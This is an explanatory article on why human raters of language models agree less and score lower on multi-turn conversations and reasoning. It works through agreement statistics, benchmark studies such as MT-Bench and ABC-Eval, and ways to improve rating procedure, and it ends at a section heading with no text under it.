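# Why raters give lower and less consistent scores for multi-turn dialogue and reasoning, and how to tell subjective criteria from weak models

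## What raters are asked to score and how their agreement is measured

In human evaluation of a language model, people called raters (or annotators or graders) read the model's output and record a verdict on it. Raters range from crowdworkers paid by the task to research mathematicians. Developers use their verdicts to compare models and to check whether a second language model, an "LLM judge", can do the same job. Because a verdict may depend as much on the rater as on the answer, researchers usually give the same material to two or more people and report how far they agree. Raters mostly agree on short factual questions, but they often agree less on long conversations and on the quality of reasoning, and the scores there are often lower too. The lower agreement and the lower scores may have different causes.

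### A fact, a conversation and a proof

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. They wrote each question to have only one indisputable answer, and a grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading rules of a revised version, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), illustrate these grades with the question "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?" Giving both names is correct, even in lower case. Giving only "Malia" is incorrect, as is adding a third child called Susan, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. If a response hedges, the grader looks for the name given as the final answer.

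Raters have little room to disagree when they compare short answers with a reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators who did this reached a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest, at 0.85, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, probably because some of the reference answers were ambiguous.

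Suppose a user asks for help planning a dinner and mentions in the first message that one guest cannot eat nuts. Over five exchanges, the model suggests a sensible starter, main course, side dish and wine, then an almond cake. A rater who sees only the last exchange would find nothing wrong with the recipe. A rater who has read the whole conversation knows that the cake could make a guest seriously ill. That rater could fail the conversation because the model broke the most important condition, or give it credit for four good replies out of five. The instruction "rate this conversation from 1 to 5" does not specify which approach to take.

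Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It writes the numbers as 2k + 1 and 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and notes that 2 divides the result. The conclusion and the algebra are correct, but because the proof uses k for both numbers, it covers only the case where they are equal. A general proof needs 2j + 1 and 2k + 1. Some graders will see an easily fixed notation error, others will see a proof of a weaker claim, and a tired grader may not notice the problem.

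Studies of real grading have found all of these reactions. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) traces many disagreements between teaching assistants to an error that one of them had missed. The LLM grader in the same study differed from the humans because it marked students down for skipping steps that the conventions of the course allowed them to skip. Experts who graded graduate-level proofs for *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, set different boundaries for partial credit, and the kappa between two of them was only 0.52 to 0.57.

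### Checkable criteria and judgement criteria

A criterion is the quality a rater judges. It is checkable if a known answer, a test or an explicit condition can settle it, as with the names of the Obama children. With a judgement criterion, the rater decides what counts as good and how much each fault matters. Most tasks contain both kinds. The dinner conversation has a checkable condition (no nuts), but the rater must decide how much to lower the score if a response breaks it.

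*IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, asks graders to give each proof an overall progress grade from 0 to 3 and to fill in eight yes-or-no categories. On 18 questions that several graders marked, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct and 68.9% of the time on whether the proof showed mathematical insight. Graders who flipped a coin for each yes-or-no answer would agree 50% of the time.

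Their agreement on "incorrect logic" was lower still, at 66.7%. Whether a step follows is an objective question, and a computer can settle it for a proof in a formal language. But a person reading ordinary mathematical prose has to decide how much the writer may leave unsaid, and can also overlook a gap. So low agreement on a criterion is not enough to show that it is subjective.

Scoring "reasoning" can mean checking a final answer against a reference or judging the steps that led to it. When raters check only the answer, a mathematics problem is no harder to grade than a factual question, and kappa between the annotators was at least 0.95 on the mathematical datasets in the hallucination study. For judging steps, *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that two experts who independently marked 65 written answers gave exactly the same mark in 32.3% of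 cases. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges of whole proofs were 90.4% accurate, but the two figures measure different things. Exact agreement gets harder as the number of available marks grows, while accuracy compares a judge with a reference verdict, not with another judge. A score for the answer is also a poor substitute for a score for the steps, because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument or make an arithmetical slip at the end of a good one.

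### Rating formats

Researchers also choose how much the rater sees and how the rater judges it. *Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* (2024), a survey of dialogue research, distinguishes turn-level rating, which scores one reply, from dialogue-level rating, which scores the whole conversation. It also distinguishes rating each model on its own from choosing the better of two models.

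A dialogue-level score can differ from the average of the turn-level scores. Repetition and contradiction exist only between turns, so a rater who scores each reply in isolation cannot catch them. Raters also weigh the turns unevenly. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with chatbots for six turns on each side, marked each reply as they went, and gave the chatbot a score from 1 to 5 at the end. The marks for later replies predicted the final score better than the marks for earlier ones, possibly because raters remembered the later replies better. A mistake in the fifth exchange may therefore lower the final score more than the same mistake in the second.

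To score conversations from 1 to 5, a rater must keep a stable idea of what a 3 means from one conversation to the next. Choosing the better of two conversations doesn't require this, which is why *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) treats comparison as the easier task. However, a comparison shows only which conversation the rater prefers, not whether either is good.

Smith and colleagues found that the rating format can greatly change the apparent size of a difference between two chatbots, and that no format was the most sensitive for every pair. They asked raters which chatbot they would prefer in a long conversation, one tuned on dialogue or one with no such tuning. Raters who chose between the two reply by reply favoured the tuned chatbot in 93% of conversations, while those who read complete conversations side by side favoured it 70% of the time. Another pair of chatbots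 differed only in the length of their replies. Raters who read complete conversations side by side chose the wordier one 77% of the time, but separate scores from 1 to 5 translated into a win rate of 58% for it.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies, because raters sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do so varies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who pick at random between two categories will agree half the time, and among three categories a third of the time.

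Chance-corrected measures take this luck out. Cohen's kappa, the most common, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of answers to which both raters gave the same score. Expected agreement is the share they would match on by chance if each assigned passes and fails at random, keeping their own overall pass rate. The numerator is how far observed agreement exceeds expected agreement, and the denominator is the most it could exceed it.

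Suppose two raters each pass 50 of 100 answers and agree on 84. Since their totals match, the 16 disagreements must split evenly.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Rater A fails | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

By chance, the raters would both pass an answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and both fail it with the same probability, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68, which is lower than the raw agreement of 84% because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. This correction lowers the score much more when nearly every verdict is the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human annotators agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of 0.067.

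Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, which is calculated from all raters' pooled verdicts. In the case above, alpha is also about 0.68. It is practical because it works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and can account for the size of a disagreement. If the analyst treats the steps on a scale from 1 to 5 as equal distances, each disagreement counts as the square of the gap, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

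This choice affects the measured agreement. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items, the same data give an alpha of 0.743 when the values are treated only as labels and 0.849 when they are treated as evenly spaced points on a scale. Kappa has a weighted version that also gives partial credit for near misses, so a reported "kappa = 0.6" for ratings from 1 to 5 is hard to interpret unless the paper names the weighting.

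*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters sort a complete set of items into categories. Artstein and Poesio's derivation places alpha closer to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which, like alpha, pools the rates at which the raters use each category. Kappa and pi usually differ only slightly. In Artstein and Poesio's example, two coders agree on 70% of 100 utterances and use the categories at somewhat different rates, which gives a kappa of 0.348 and a pi of 0.341.

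None of these figures measures correctness. Artstein and Poesio note that two raters with the same prejudice will agree while both are wrong. James adds that low agreement may come from ambiguous material rather than careless work.

### What goes into a score

To say where disagreement comes from, it helps to break a single score into parts. Write r for the rater, a for the answer and t for the occasion:

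score(r, a, t) = q(a) + l(r) + d(r, a) + e(r, a, t)

- q(a) is the quality of the answer.
- l(r) is leniency, the rater's steady tendency to score higher or lower than others.
- d(r, a) is rater-by-answer disagreement, what remains between raters over a particular answer once leniency is out of the way.
- e(r, a, t) is within-rater inconsistency, the difference between this score and the one the same rater would typically give the same answer on other days.

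Suppose the proof about odd numbers is worth 3 out of 5. One grader is half a point stricter than colleagues on everything (l = −0.5) but cares little about notation, and so scores this proof a full point higher than that strictness would predict (d = +1). It is also the first proof of the morning and the grader is feeling generous (e = +0.5), so the score is 3 − 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.

For a checkable criterion, q is a fact, at least in principle, but a judgement criterion may have no correct score independent of the raters. In that case, q can only mean the average score that a large group of comparable raters would give.

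The model is standard in educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) sets out a version for LLM judges, in which the choice of model and the wording of the prompt replace the human rater. *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors, uses other names for the same parts. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) describes the book's "level" errors, which correspond to leniency, and its "pattern" noise, which is the interaction of judge and case. The book's formula, restated in *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), is system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², where the pattern term includes the effects of mood, fatigue and the like.

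Leniency, l(r), shifts all of one rater's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change how that rater ranks the answers. It also cancels out when the same rater chooses between two answers, because l(r) applies to both. Rater-by-answer disagreement still affects that choice, and it is the hardest part to interpret because it can come from either a defensible view about notation or a consistent misreading of the instructions.

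To separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater, a study needs the same person to score the same item more than once. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did this on a small scale by including five questions twice in the annotators' work. Without such repeats, a study can't estimate the two separately.

### Why scatter does not lower an average

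Raters can agree with each other and still give inaccurate scores. Suppose an answer deserves a 4. If five raters all give it a 3, they agree perfectly, but their average is one point too low. Scores of 3, 5, 4, 3 and 5 show poor agreement but average to the correct 4.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman tells Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors, noise is their variability, and the mean squared error is bias² + noise². This comes to 0 + 0.8 for the raters who disagreed and 1 + 0 for the unanimous raters. The total error is similar, but only the unanimous group lowered the score. The equation requires a true value, so it does not extend to evaluative judgements, as Hai-Jew reports from the book. Noise in those judgements can still be measured, because that requires only several verdicts on the same answer.

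Across a whole set of answers, the mean score is also the mean of q if l, d and e each average to zero, however large the scatter. Low agreement on conversations therefore has to be explained by what makes raters differ or by how the agreement statistic behaves. A low average needs a cause that pushes scores in one direction, such as worse answers, stricter raters or a scoring rule that turns one fault into a failure. A long and difficult proof may lower the score because the model gets it wrong, and also lower agreement because graders find it hard to follow.

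Rater errors don't always average to zero. If an answer deserves a 5 on a scale that ends at 5, raters can only err by scoring it too low. Differences in leniency cancel only if the same raters, or a random sample from the same pool, score everything being compared. Smith and colleagues found that their scores for individual chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because the mix of crowdworkers changed, so they ran all four chatbots at the same time. If a laboratory has strict specialists score its proofs and lenient crowdworkers score its trivia, the proofs will get a lower average even when the answers are equally good.

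## Where agreement and scores fall, and where they do not

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because the raters, the scale and the statistic usually change with the task. A better comparison comes from a single study in which similar raters judge short and long conversations, or maths and creative writing, under the same instructions. In the best known of these studies, a second turn of conversation did not lower agreement.

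### The second turn in MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench when most tests of language models used short questions that a program could mark. MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten each in writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM and humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, compared anonymous answers from two of six models at a time. They chose the better first reply or declared a tie, then did the same for the follow-up. For some maths and reasoning questions, they could also see a reference solution.

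Raw agreement between labellers was 63% on first turns and 67% on second turns, against 33% by chance. Excluding ties, it was 81% and 82%, against 50% by chance. The first two figures are each based on about 700 votes, so the four-point rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

Follow-ups may still be harder to judge than first questions, because agreement also depends on how far apart the two answers are. Agreement between GPT-4 and the labellers rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. Labellers also preferred Claude and GPT-3.5 more often on second turns than on first turns, perhaps because the weaker models handled follow-ups badly. If follow-ups were harder to judge but also widened the gap between models, the two effects could have cancelled out. The interface may also have raised agreement, because it showed labellers GPT-4's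 reasoning when they disagreed with it. They were willing to change their vote in 34% of these cases.

Two turns also make a very short conversation, so MT-Bench can't show what happens after ten.

### Why a win rate is not a mark

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had their lowest win rates in reasoning. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its opponents. GPT-4's was 49.3% in reasoning, compared with 56.3% in coding, 61.2% in writing, 66.1% in maths, 66.2% in extraction, 67.9% in roleplay, 72.2% in humanities and 76.6% in STEM. GPT-3.5's was 32.6% in reasoning.

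These figures depend on the opponents and on ties, so they can't be read as marks in eight subjects. Two models will tie every time if both solve every problem or both fail every problem. In maths, GPT-3.5 came close to GPT-4, with 63.8% against 66.1%. Zheng and colleagues explain that both models failed some of the hard questions, and that GPT-4 was still significantly better when compared directly with GPT-3.5.

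Ties also lowered win rates in reasoning. Without ties, every comparison has one winner, so the win rates of six models must average 50% and add up to 300%. The four models with published figures add up to only 110% in reasoning, against 183% in STEM. Even if the other two beat those four every time, they would add only 180%, for a total of 290%, so some comparisons must have been ties. Because a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones, GPT-4's 49.3% in reasoning doesn't show that it reasoned worse than it wrote.

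### The German votes, category by category

Zheng and colleagues do not break down agreement between humans by category, but the German version of their test, MT-Bench, allows this. Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, translated MT-Bench into German and three other languages. Human raters compared German answers from two versions of a small model, which differed in the languages of their training examples. Raters could prefer either answer, declare a tie or mark both as unhelpful. They agreed on 56% of first turns and 52% of second turns.

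| Category | Agreement, first turn | Agreement, second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 85% | 77% |
| Humanities | 77% | 66% |
| Coding | 61% | 33% |
| Reasoning | 60% | 66% |
| STEM | 54% | 26% |
| Extraction | 48% | 62% |
| Writing | 46% | 29% |
| Roleplay | 33% | 41% |

On first turns, categories with checkable criteria generally rank above those that depend on judgement. Maths is at the top, reasoning is in the middle, and writing and roleplay are at the bottom. Humanities questions are an exception to this pattern.

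The samples are too small to compare most categories reliably. Weber and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.37 from 66 first-turn items and 0.36 from 62 second-turn items, which leaves about eight items per category on each turn. One extra disagreement can therefore change a category's agreement rate by more than ten percentage points. The first-turn gap between maths and roleplay is probably too wide to be chance, but chance could explain the gap between reasoning and writing, and most of the changes between turns. The two overall kappas are a better guide to the effect of the second turn, and they are almost identical.

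Raters may also have agreed often on maths because both versions of the model were weak at it, as they were at reasoning and coding. Raters could mark both answers as unhelpful, and two people can easily agree that two answers are wrong. In that case, weak models would have raised agreement, whereas people usually expect them to lower it.

GPT-4's own consistency on the English questions follows a similar pattern. When Zheng and colleagues showed it pairs of answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same for 86% of maths and coding pairs and 76% of reasoning pairs, but for only 42% of writing pairs and 36% of humanities pairs. Yet in a separate check on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, so its consistency on maths does not show that its verdicts were correct.

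### Where longer conversations do lower agreement

In *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors, raters agreed slightly but consistently less on multi-turn items than on single-turn ones. The items are single student questions and conversations of five to eight turns in maths, physics and chemistry, each meant to tempt a tutor into bad teaching, such as handing over the answer. Undergraduates judged whether the science was sound and the student realistic. Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each item posed the intended risk, and crowdworkers answered a simplified version of the doctoral students' question. The table gives kappa for single-turn items first and multi-turn items second.

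| Raters and their question | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: is the item valid? | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Doctoral students: does it pose the risk? | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.75, 0.71 |
| Crowdworkers: does it pose the risk? | 0.73, 0.67 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.70, 0.66 |

Agreement is lower for conversations in all nine cells, by 0.03 to 0.06. The mean drop is 0.043, though Hazra and colleagues report it as 0.05. They suggest that raters of a conversation could not always tell when the risk emerged, or whether an early turn was already part of it.

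The drop is smaller than the difference between the two questions. Average kappa was 0.81 for validity and 0.73 for risk, although the raters also changed. Maths had the highest agreement in every row, so multi-step problems did not make these items harder to agree on. The main limit of the comparison is that the raters were checking test material, not scoring a model's answers.

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, had people score model output, and the drop in agreement was larger. They adjusted the internal activations of a small Llama model to make it more empathetic, then asked annotators to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with ten statements about its replies. For one pair of annotators, mean kappa was 0.764 on 88 single-turn items and 0.644 on 112 multi-turn items. These means exclude a statement about internal contradictions that had proved unreliable.

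Agreement was lower in multi-turn dialogue on all ten statements. It fell most on whether the reply fulfilled the user's request, from a kappa of 0.895 to 0.699. On whether the emotional tone matched the situation, kappa fell from 0.813 to 0.680. It fell least on internal contradictions, where it was already low, from 0.395 to 0.342. Chebrolu and colleagues attribute the drop to annotators basing their judgements on different turns. One annotator might judge "fulfills the user's request" by the latest message while another judges it by the original request.

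Part of the drop could also come from the kappa statistic itself. The model versions' average scores ranged from 2.20 to 3.53 on single-turn items but only from 3.08 to 3.44 on multi-turn items. Kappa tends to be lower when the rated material is more alike, even if raters make errors of the same size. The 0.12 is also a rough estimate, because there was only one pair of annotators and each format used different items.

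### How agreement varies within the same conversations

Changing the criterion while keeping the conversations the same has a much larger effect. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had language models play both user and chatbot in casual dialogues, which averaged about nine turns across the full collection. They chose 100 dialogues per language, deliberately including many with faults. In English, Chinese, French and Portuguese, two trained annotators read each dialogue, marked which of eight faults the chatbot showed and gave the dialogue an overall score from 1 to 5.

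| Criterion | Alpha across the four languages |
|---|---|
| Non-factual | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Lacks empathy | 0.39 to 0.54 |
| Irrelevant | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| Incoherent | 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Repetitive | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Overall score | 0.26 to 0.47 |

The annotators could look up factual claims, and they agreed well on them even though the claims were spread over a whole conversation. In each language, alpha was at least 0.4 higher for factual errors than for repetition. Some of that gap comes from how rare the faults were. The French annotators agreed on repetition in 97% of dialogues, yet alpha was only 0.39. But the English annotators did disagree more about repetition, with raw agreement of 76%, compared with 94% for factual errors.

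An annotator marking a dialogue as repetitive has to decide when a repeated point becomes "unnecessary". Annotators can also miss a contradiction, or disagree about whether a change of emphasis counts as one, even though contradictions look easier to settle.

But annotators can also agree closely on coherence. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), a collection of conversations whose tone shifts, annotators rated coherence across turns on a scale of 1 to 5 and reached an alpha of 0.964. That alpha treats near misses as partial agreement, while the annotators in Mendonça and colleagues' study had to judge whether a fault was present, yes or no. The two studies also used different material, so their figures show only that agreement on coherence can vary widely.

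Agreement varies just as widely in medical conversations. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports kappas for human raters on six scores given to multi-turn dialogues and to models' handling of them. Kappa was 0.81 for adherence to the clinical guideline, 0.73 for naming the right guideline and 0.53 for detecting its content. For two scores of the conversation's own quality, it was 0.29 and −0.01. On the score with a kappa of −0.01, the two groups of raters gave identical scores 97% of the time and nearly every conversation got full marks, so that kappa is weak evidence of how people judge conversations.

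### What the rater has to decide

Agreement also depends on the form of the question, and comparison is not always easier. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, the same three raters agreed on 74.6% of yes-or-no labels but on only 57.6% of choices between two replies. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 for the labels and from −0.02 to 0.23, close to chance, for the choices.

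Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ran into the same difficulty in a pilot study reported in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, which tested whether a model's next line was a reasonable continuation of a dialogue. Raters could say whether a line made sense, but struggled to say which of two sensible lines was more reasonable. Making them choose added noise and lowered agreement, so Subasic and colleagues switched to a yes-or-no question. As in MT-Bench, comparison works well when one reply is clearly worse but badly when both are acceptable.

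The most extreme contrast in agreement comes from conversations about suicide and self-harm. Nearly all the longer ones had three user messages. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians a list of specific behaviours to look for in a model's final reply, such as naming a crisis service. Kappa between the clinicians was 0.64. When clinicians instead labelled the safety of each turn in the same conversations, kappa was about 0.03, and the researchers therefore withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis. Experts can thus agree well or hardly at all about the same conversations, depending on what they have to decide. The result doesn't prove that turn-by-turn rating can't work, because the two tasks differed in their criteria as well as in the number of replies to label.

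Raters do agree less on longer conversations, as is usually claimed, but the effect of length alone is modest. Kappa fell by about 0.04 in the tutoring study and 0.12 in the empathy study, where raters labelled or scored whole exchanges. The two studies of side-by-side votes show no clear drop, though they cover only two turns. For reasoning, agreement depends on what raters judge. Maths had the highest agreement in both the tutoring study and the German votes, and IMProofBench graders agreed far more on final results than on mathematical insight.

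### Whether the scores fall too

Scores often drop in longer conversations, but less regularly than agreement does. The 25 models in Rein and colleagues' test met 74.2% of the clinicians' weighted criteria in single-turn conversations and 68.5% in multi-turn ones. Three LLM judges gave these scores by majority vote, so the gap can't come directly from human raters becoming stricter. The longer conversations may have been harder or had more demanding criteria. Rein and colleagues decline to name a cause.

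In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools while talking to a user, every agent scored lower on both follow-up requests than on the first. Every agent completed fewer than 40% of the dialogues.

In the tutoring study, LLM judges found harmful teaching more often in conversations than in single replies, by an average of 6 points in physics and chemistry and 11 in maths. The rate of one type of harm, which includes encouraging students to depend on the tutor, rose from 17.7% to 77.8%, but the rate of false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. The conversations differed from the single questions in more than length, because Hazra and colleagues wrote them so that the student's pressure on the tutor grew with each turn.

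Human scores in the empathy study did not generally fall from single-turn to multi-turn items. The unmodified model's average rose from 2.54 to 3.08 out of 5, and the average for a version instructed to be empathetic rose from 2.20 to 3.21. The most successful modified version fell slightly, from 3.53 to 3.44. These averages rest on only 10 to 46 items each, but they show that lower agreement can come with higher scores.

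Within a single format, too, lower agreement does not always come with lower scores. The clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether a reply had recognised the crisis, yet the median model met 82.5% of those criteria. They agreed more on whether the reply had calmed the situation, but the median model met only 46.0% of those criteria. In the tutoring study, maths had the highest agreement between raters and the largest average rise in harmful teaching.

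## First explanation: rater error and vague instructions

The simplest explanation for low agreement is that raters make mistakes. In its strongest form, this view holds that careful, well-informed raters with clear instructions would give much the same scores, so most disagreement is measurement error that better procedure would remove. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue similarly that judges, doctors and insurance underwriters differ over identical cases far more than their organisations realise. Their remedy, which they call decision hygiene, is to split a judgement into parts, assess each separately, collect several independent opinions and leave the overall verdict until last. They accept that competent people will differ somewhat, but think the actual differences are much too large.

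Many researchers who collect human labels assume that disagreement comes from rater error and vague instructions. They revise the instructions until agreement is acceptable, then settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote. If the assumption holds for conversations and reasoning, better procedures should bring agreement close to the level for factual questions, and raters who disagree with each other should also often disagree with their own earlier scores.

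### Mistakes in rating conversations

To score a long conversation, a rater has to remember it and turn many impressions into one number. Smith and colleagues found that their raters gave more weight to later replies, and they connect this to two effects from psychology. People tend to give extra weight to the first things they learn (primacy) and to the last (recency), and recency is stronger when they judge immediately. So two raters with the same standards could score a conversation differently because one of them took a break before scoring it.

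Instructions may also leave unclear which turn to judge, as seems to have happened in the empathy study. Specifying the turn would remove that kind of disagreement.

The question put to raters can also be vague. Smith and colleagues asked some raters which of two replies they would prefer, others which sounded more human, and others which was more interesting. The answers were often similar. A chatbot that wrote longer replies won 63% of votes on preference, 63% on humanness and 68% on interest. Perhaps it was better in all three respects, or raters treated the three questions as one. When other raters saw all three questions side by side and marked this chatbot's replies, they did tell the qualities apart, marking 70% of the replies as engaging and 70% as human-like, but only 44% as interesting.

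Some of this error averages out when votes are combined. When raters chose between two chatbots reply by reply, the one tuned on dialogue won 80% of the preference votes. Smith and colleagues then left out the first reply, which was usually a greeting, and awarded each conversation to the chatbot with more votes. This raised the win rate to 93%. The same steps did not create a clear difference between two chatbots that raters could barely tell apart, moving the win rate only from 48% to 49%.

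Win rates varied more from one batch of data to the next when raters scored whole conversations from 1 to 5 than when they used the other formats. Part of the reason may be that each conversation yields only one such score, whereas judging every reply yields about six.

### Mistakes in grading reasoning

People who grade reasoning can miss an error. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used a five-part proof question, the hardest on an assignment in an undergraduate computer science course. One graduate and one undergraduate teaching assistant independently graded the same 30 submissions, using one rubric for solution quality and another for writing quality.

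The two graders agreed on solution quality in 86.7% of cases. They agreed at least 93% of the time on three of the five parts, but only 73% and 70% on the other two. Many of the disagreements arose because one grader had missed an error, though Mahinpei and colleagues don't say how many. This explanation predicts such disagreements, since a grader who was shown the missed error would probably change the mark. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure runs from 53% to 87%.

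Graders agreed more on writing quality, at 95.3%, even though it sounds more subjective. The rubric asked them to choose between a few described levels, which they could do without finding a hidden mistake. But raw agreement would also be high if nearly all the submissions were well written.

Graders can also lack the knowledge to judge a step. Suppose a proof relies on a published theorem that only one of two graders knows. That grader accepts the step, and the other marks it as a gap. They can settle the disagreement by looking up the theorem, but not by rereading the proof. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by telling raters of conversations that mix text and images to treat questions beyond their knowledge, such as advanced coding or finance, as ungradable.

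These mistakes explain disagreement better than they explain low scores. Raters score too high when they overlook an error or forget by the fifth exchange that a guest cannot eat nuts, and too low when they don't know the theorem. If raters overlook or forget things more often than they meet unfamiliar theorems, their errors make models look better at long conversations and hard proofs than they are.

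### What better procedure achieves

Several research teams have tried to reduce these errors. Before the empathy ratings, Chebrolu and colleagues had their three annotators practice on 75 items from a different task, a price negotiation between a buyer and a seller. Two annotators scored the items independently, then went over their disagreements, using the third annotator's scores as a reference, to settle what the ends of the scale meant.

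Chebrolu and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters. The ICC averaged 0.774 in the practice round and 0.883 in the empathy round that followed. These figures are for the average of three raters' scores, which is more reliable than one rater's score. The reliability of a single rater, by the standard conversion, rose from about 0.53 to about 0.72.

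Training may not account for the whole rise, because the practice items came from negotiation and the later ones from empathy. A final round of 200 negotiation items is a fairer comparison, and its ICC was higher still, at 0.911. But the annotators had had much more practice by then, and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The ICC also includes the third annotator's scores, so the other two may have learned to score like the third without becoming more accurate.

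Chebrolu and colleagues also checked whether tiredness lowered agreement. They calculated kappa between each pair of annotators for each successive block of 50 items in the empathy round. Average agreement stayed steady throughout, so shorter sessions would probably not have helped.

For some criteria, Chen and colleagues required raters to give a reason for the score, describe the response's strengths and weaknesses, and suggest an improvement. They say that this raised agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the gains in their own results are smaller and cover only three of the nine criteria. Agreement rose from 83.7% to 88.3% on whether the model had identified the crucial steps of a task, from 82.8% to 87.2% on whether text and images matched, and from 84.1% to 85.8% on image quality.

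A more radical change is to stop asking for overall impressions. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) introduced ABC-Eval, in which raters mark which of 16 behaviours each chatbot reply shows, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, ignoring what the user just said, or getting a fact wrong. They compared it with 1-to-5 scores for each reply, 1-to-5 scores for each conversation, and choices between two conversations. They used 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging 30 turns, and a second rater repeated the work on 100 of them.

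Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the scores and choices. "Contradicts something it said earlier" requires less judgement than "rate consistency from 1 to 5", for which the rater must decide how much one contradiction matters in a 30-turn conversation. Because of the extra detail, raters needed a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation for the final set of behaviours, compared with 2.8 minutes for the conversation-level scores.

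The ABC-Eval pilots show how hard it is to tell which change in procedure helped. In the first pilot, annotators had to watch for four to nine behaviours at once and complained that this was too much. Finch and colleagues split the work into smaller tasks for the second. The table gives alpha for each pilot.

| Pilot | Behaviours per task | All annotators | Graduate-level annotators only |
|---|---|---|---|
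| First | 4 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Second | 1 to 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Alpha rose by 0.31 overall but by only 0.11 among graduate-level annotators, so much of the overall improvement probably came from the second pilot having more graduate-level annotators. Even the smaller rise is uncertain, because the pilots used different conversations and no pilot used more than six.

In a third pilot, Finch and colleagues trained annotators by having them label practice conversations and then showing them the correct labels with explanations. The annotators improved from one practice conversation to the next, but the pilot did not show that the training raised agreement. Alpha was 0.43 for all four undergraduates and 0.45 for those who passed the final practice test, a difference too small to mean much.

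Choosing different raters may do more than changing the instructions. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) gave several groups of raters the same ABC-Eval conversations and instructions. When raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, alpha was 0.29 among crowdworkers with a good record on earlier projects and 0.61 among three chatbot developers, though the developers' figure comes from only 25 conversations.

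Experts may agree because they notice more mistakes, or because working on chatbots has taught them to care about the same things. Alpha between the developers and the crowdworkers was only 0.33. The developers also saw larger differences between the chatbots than any other group did. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict how ordinary people would judge a chatbot.

### Asking the same person twice

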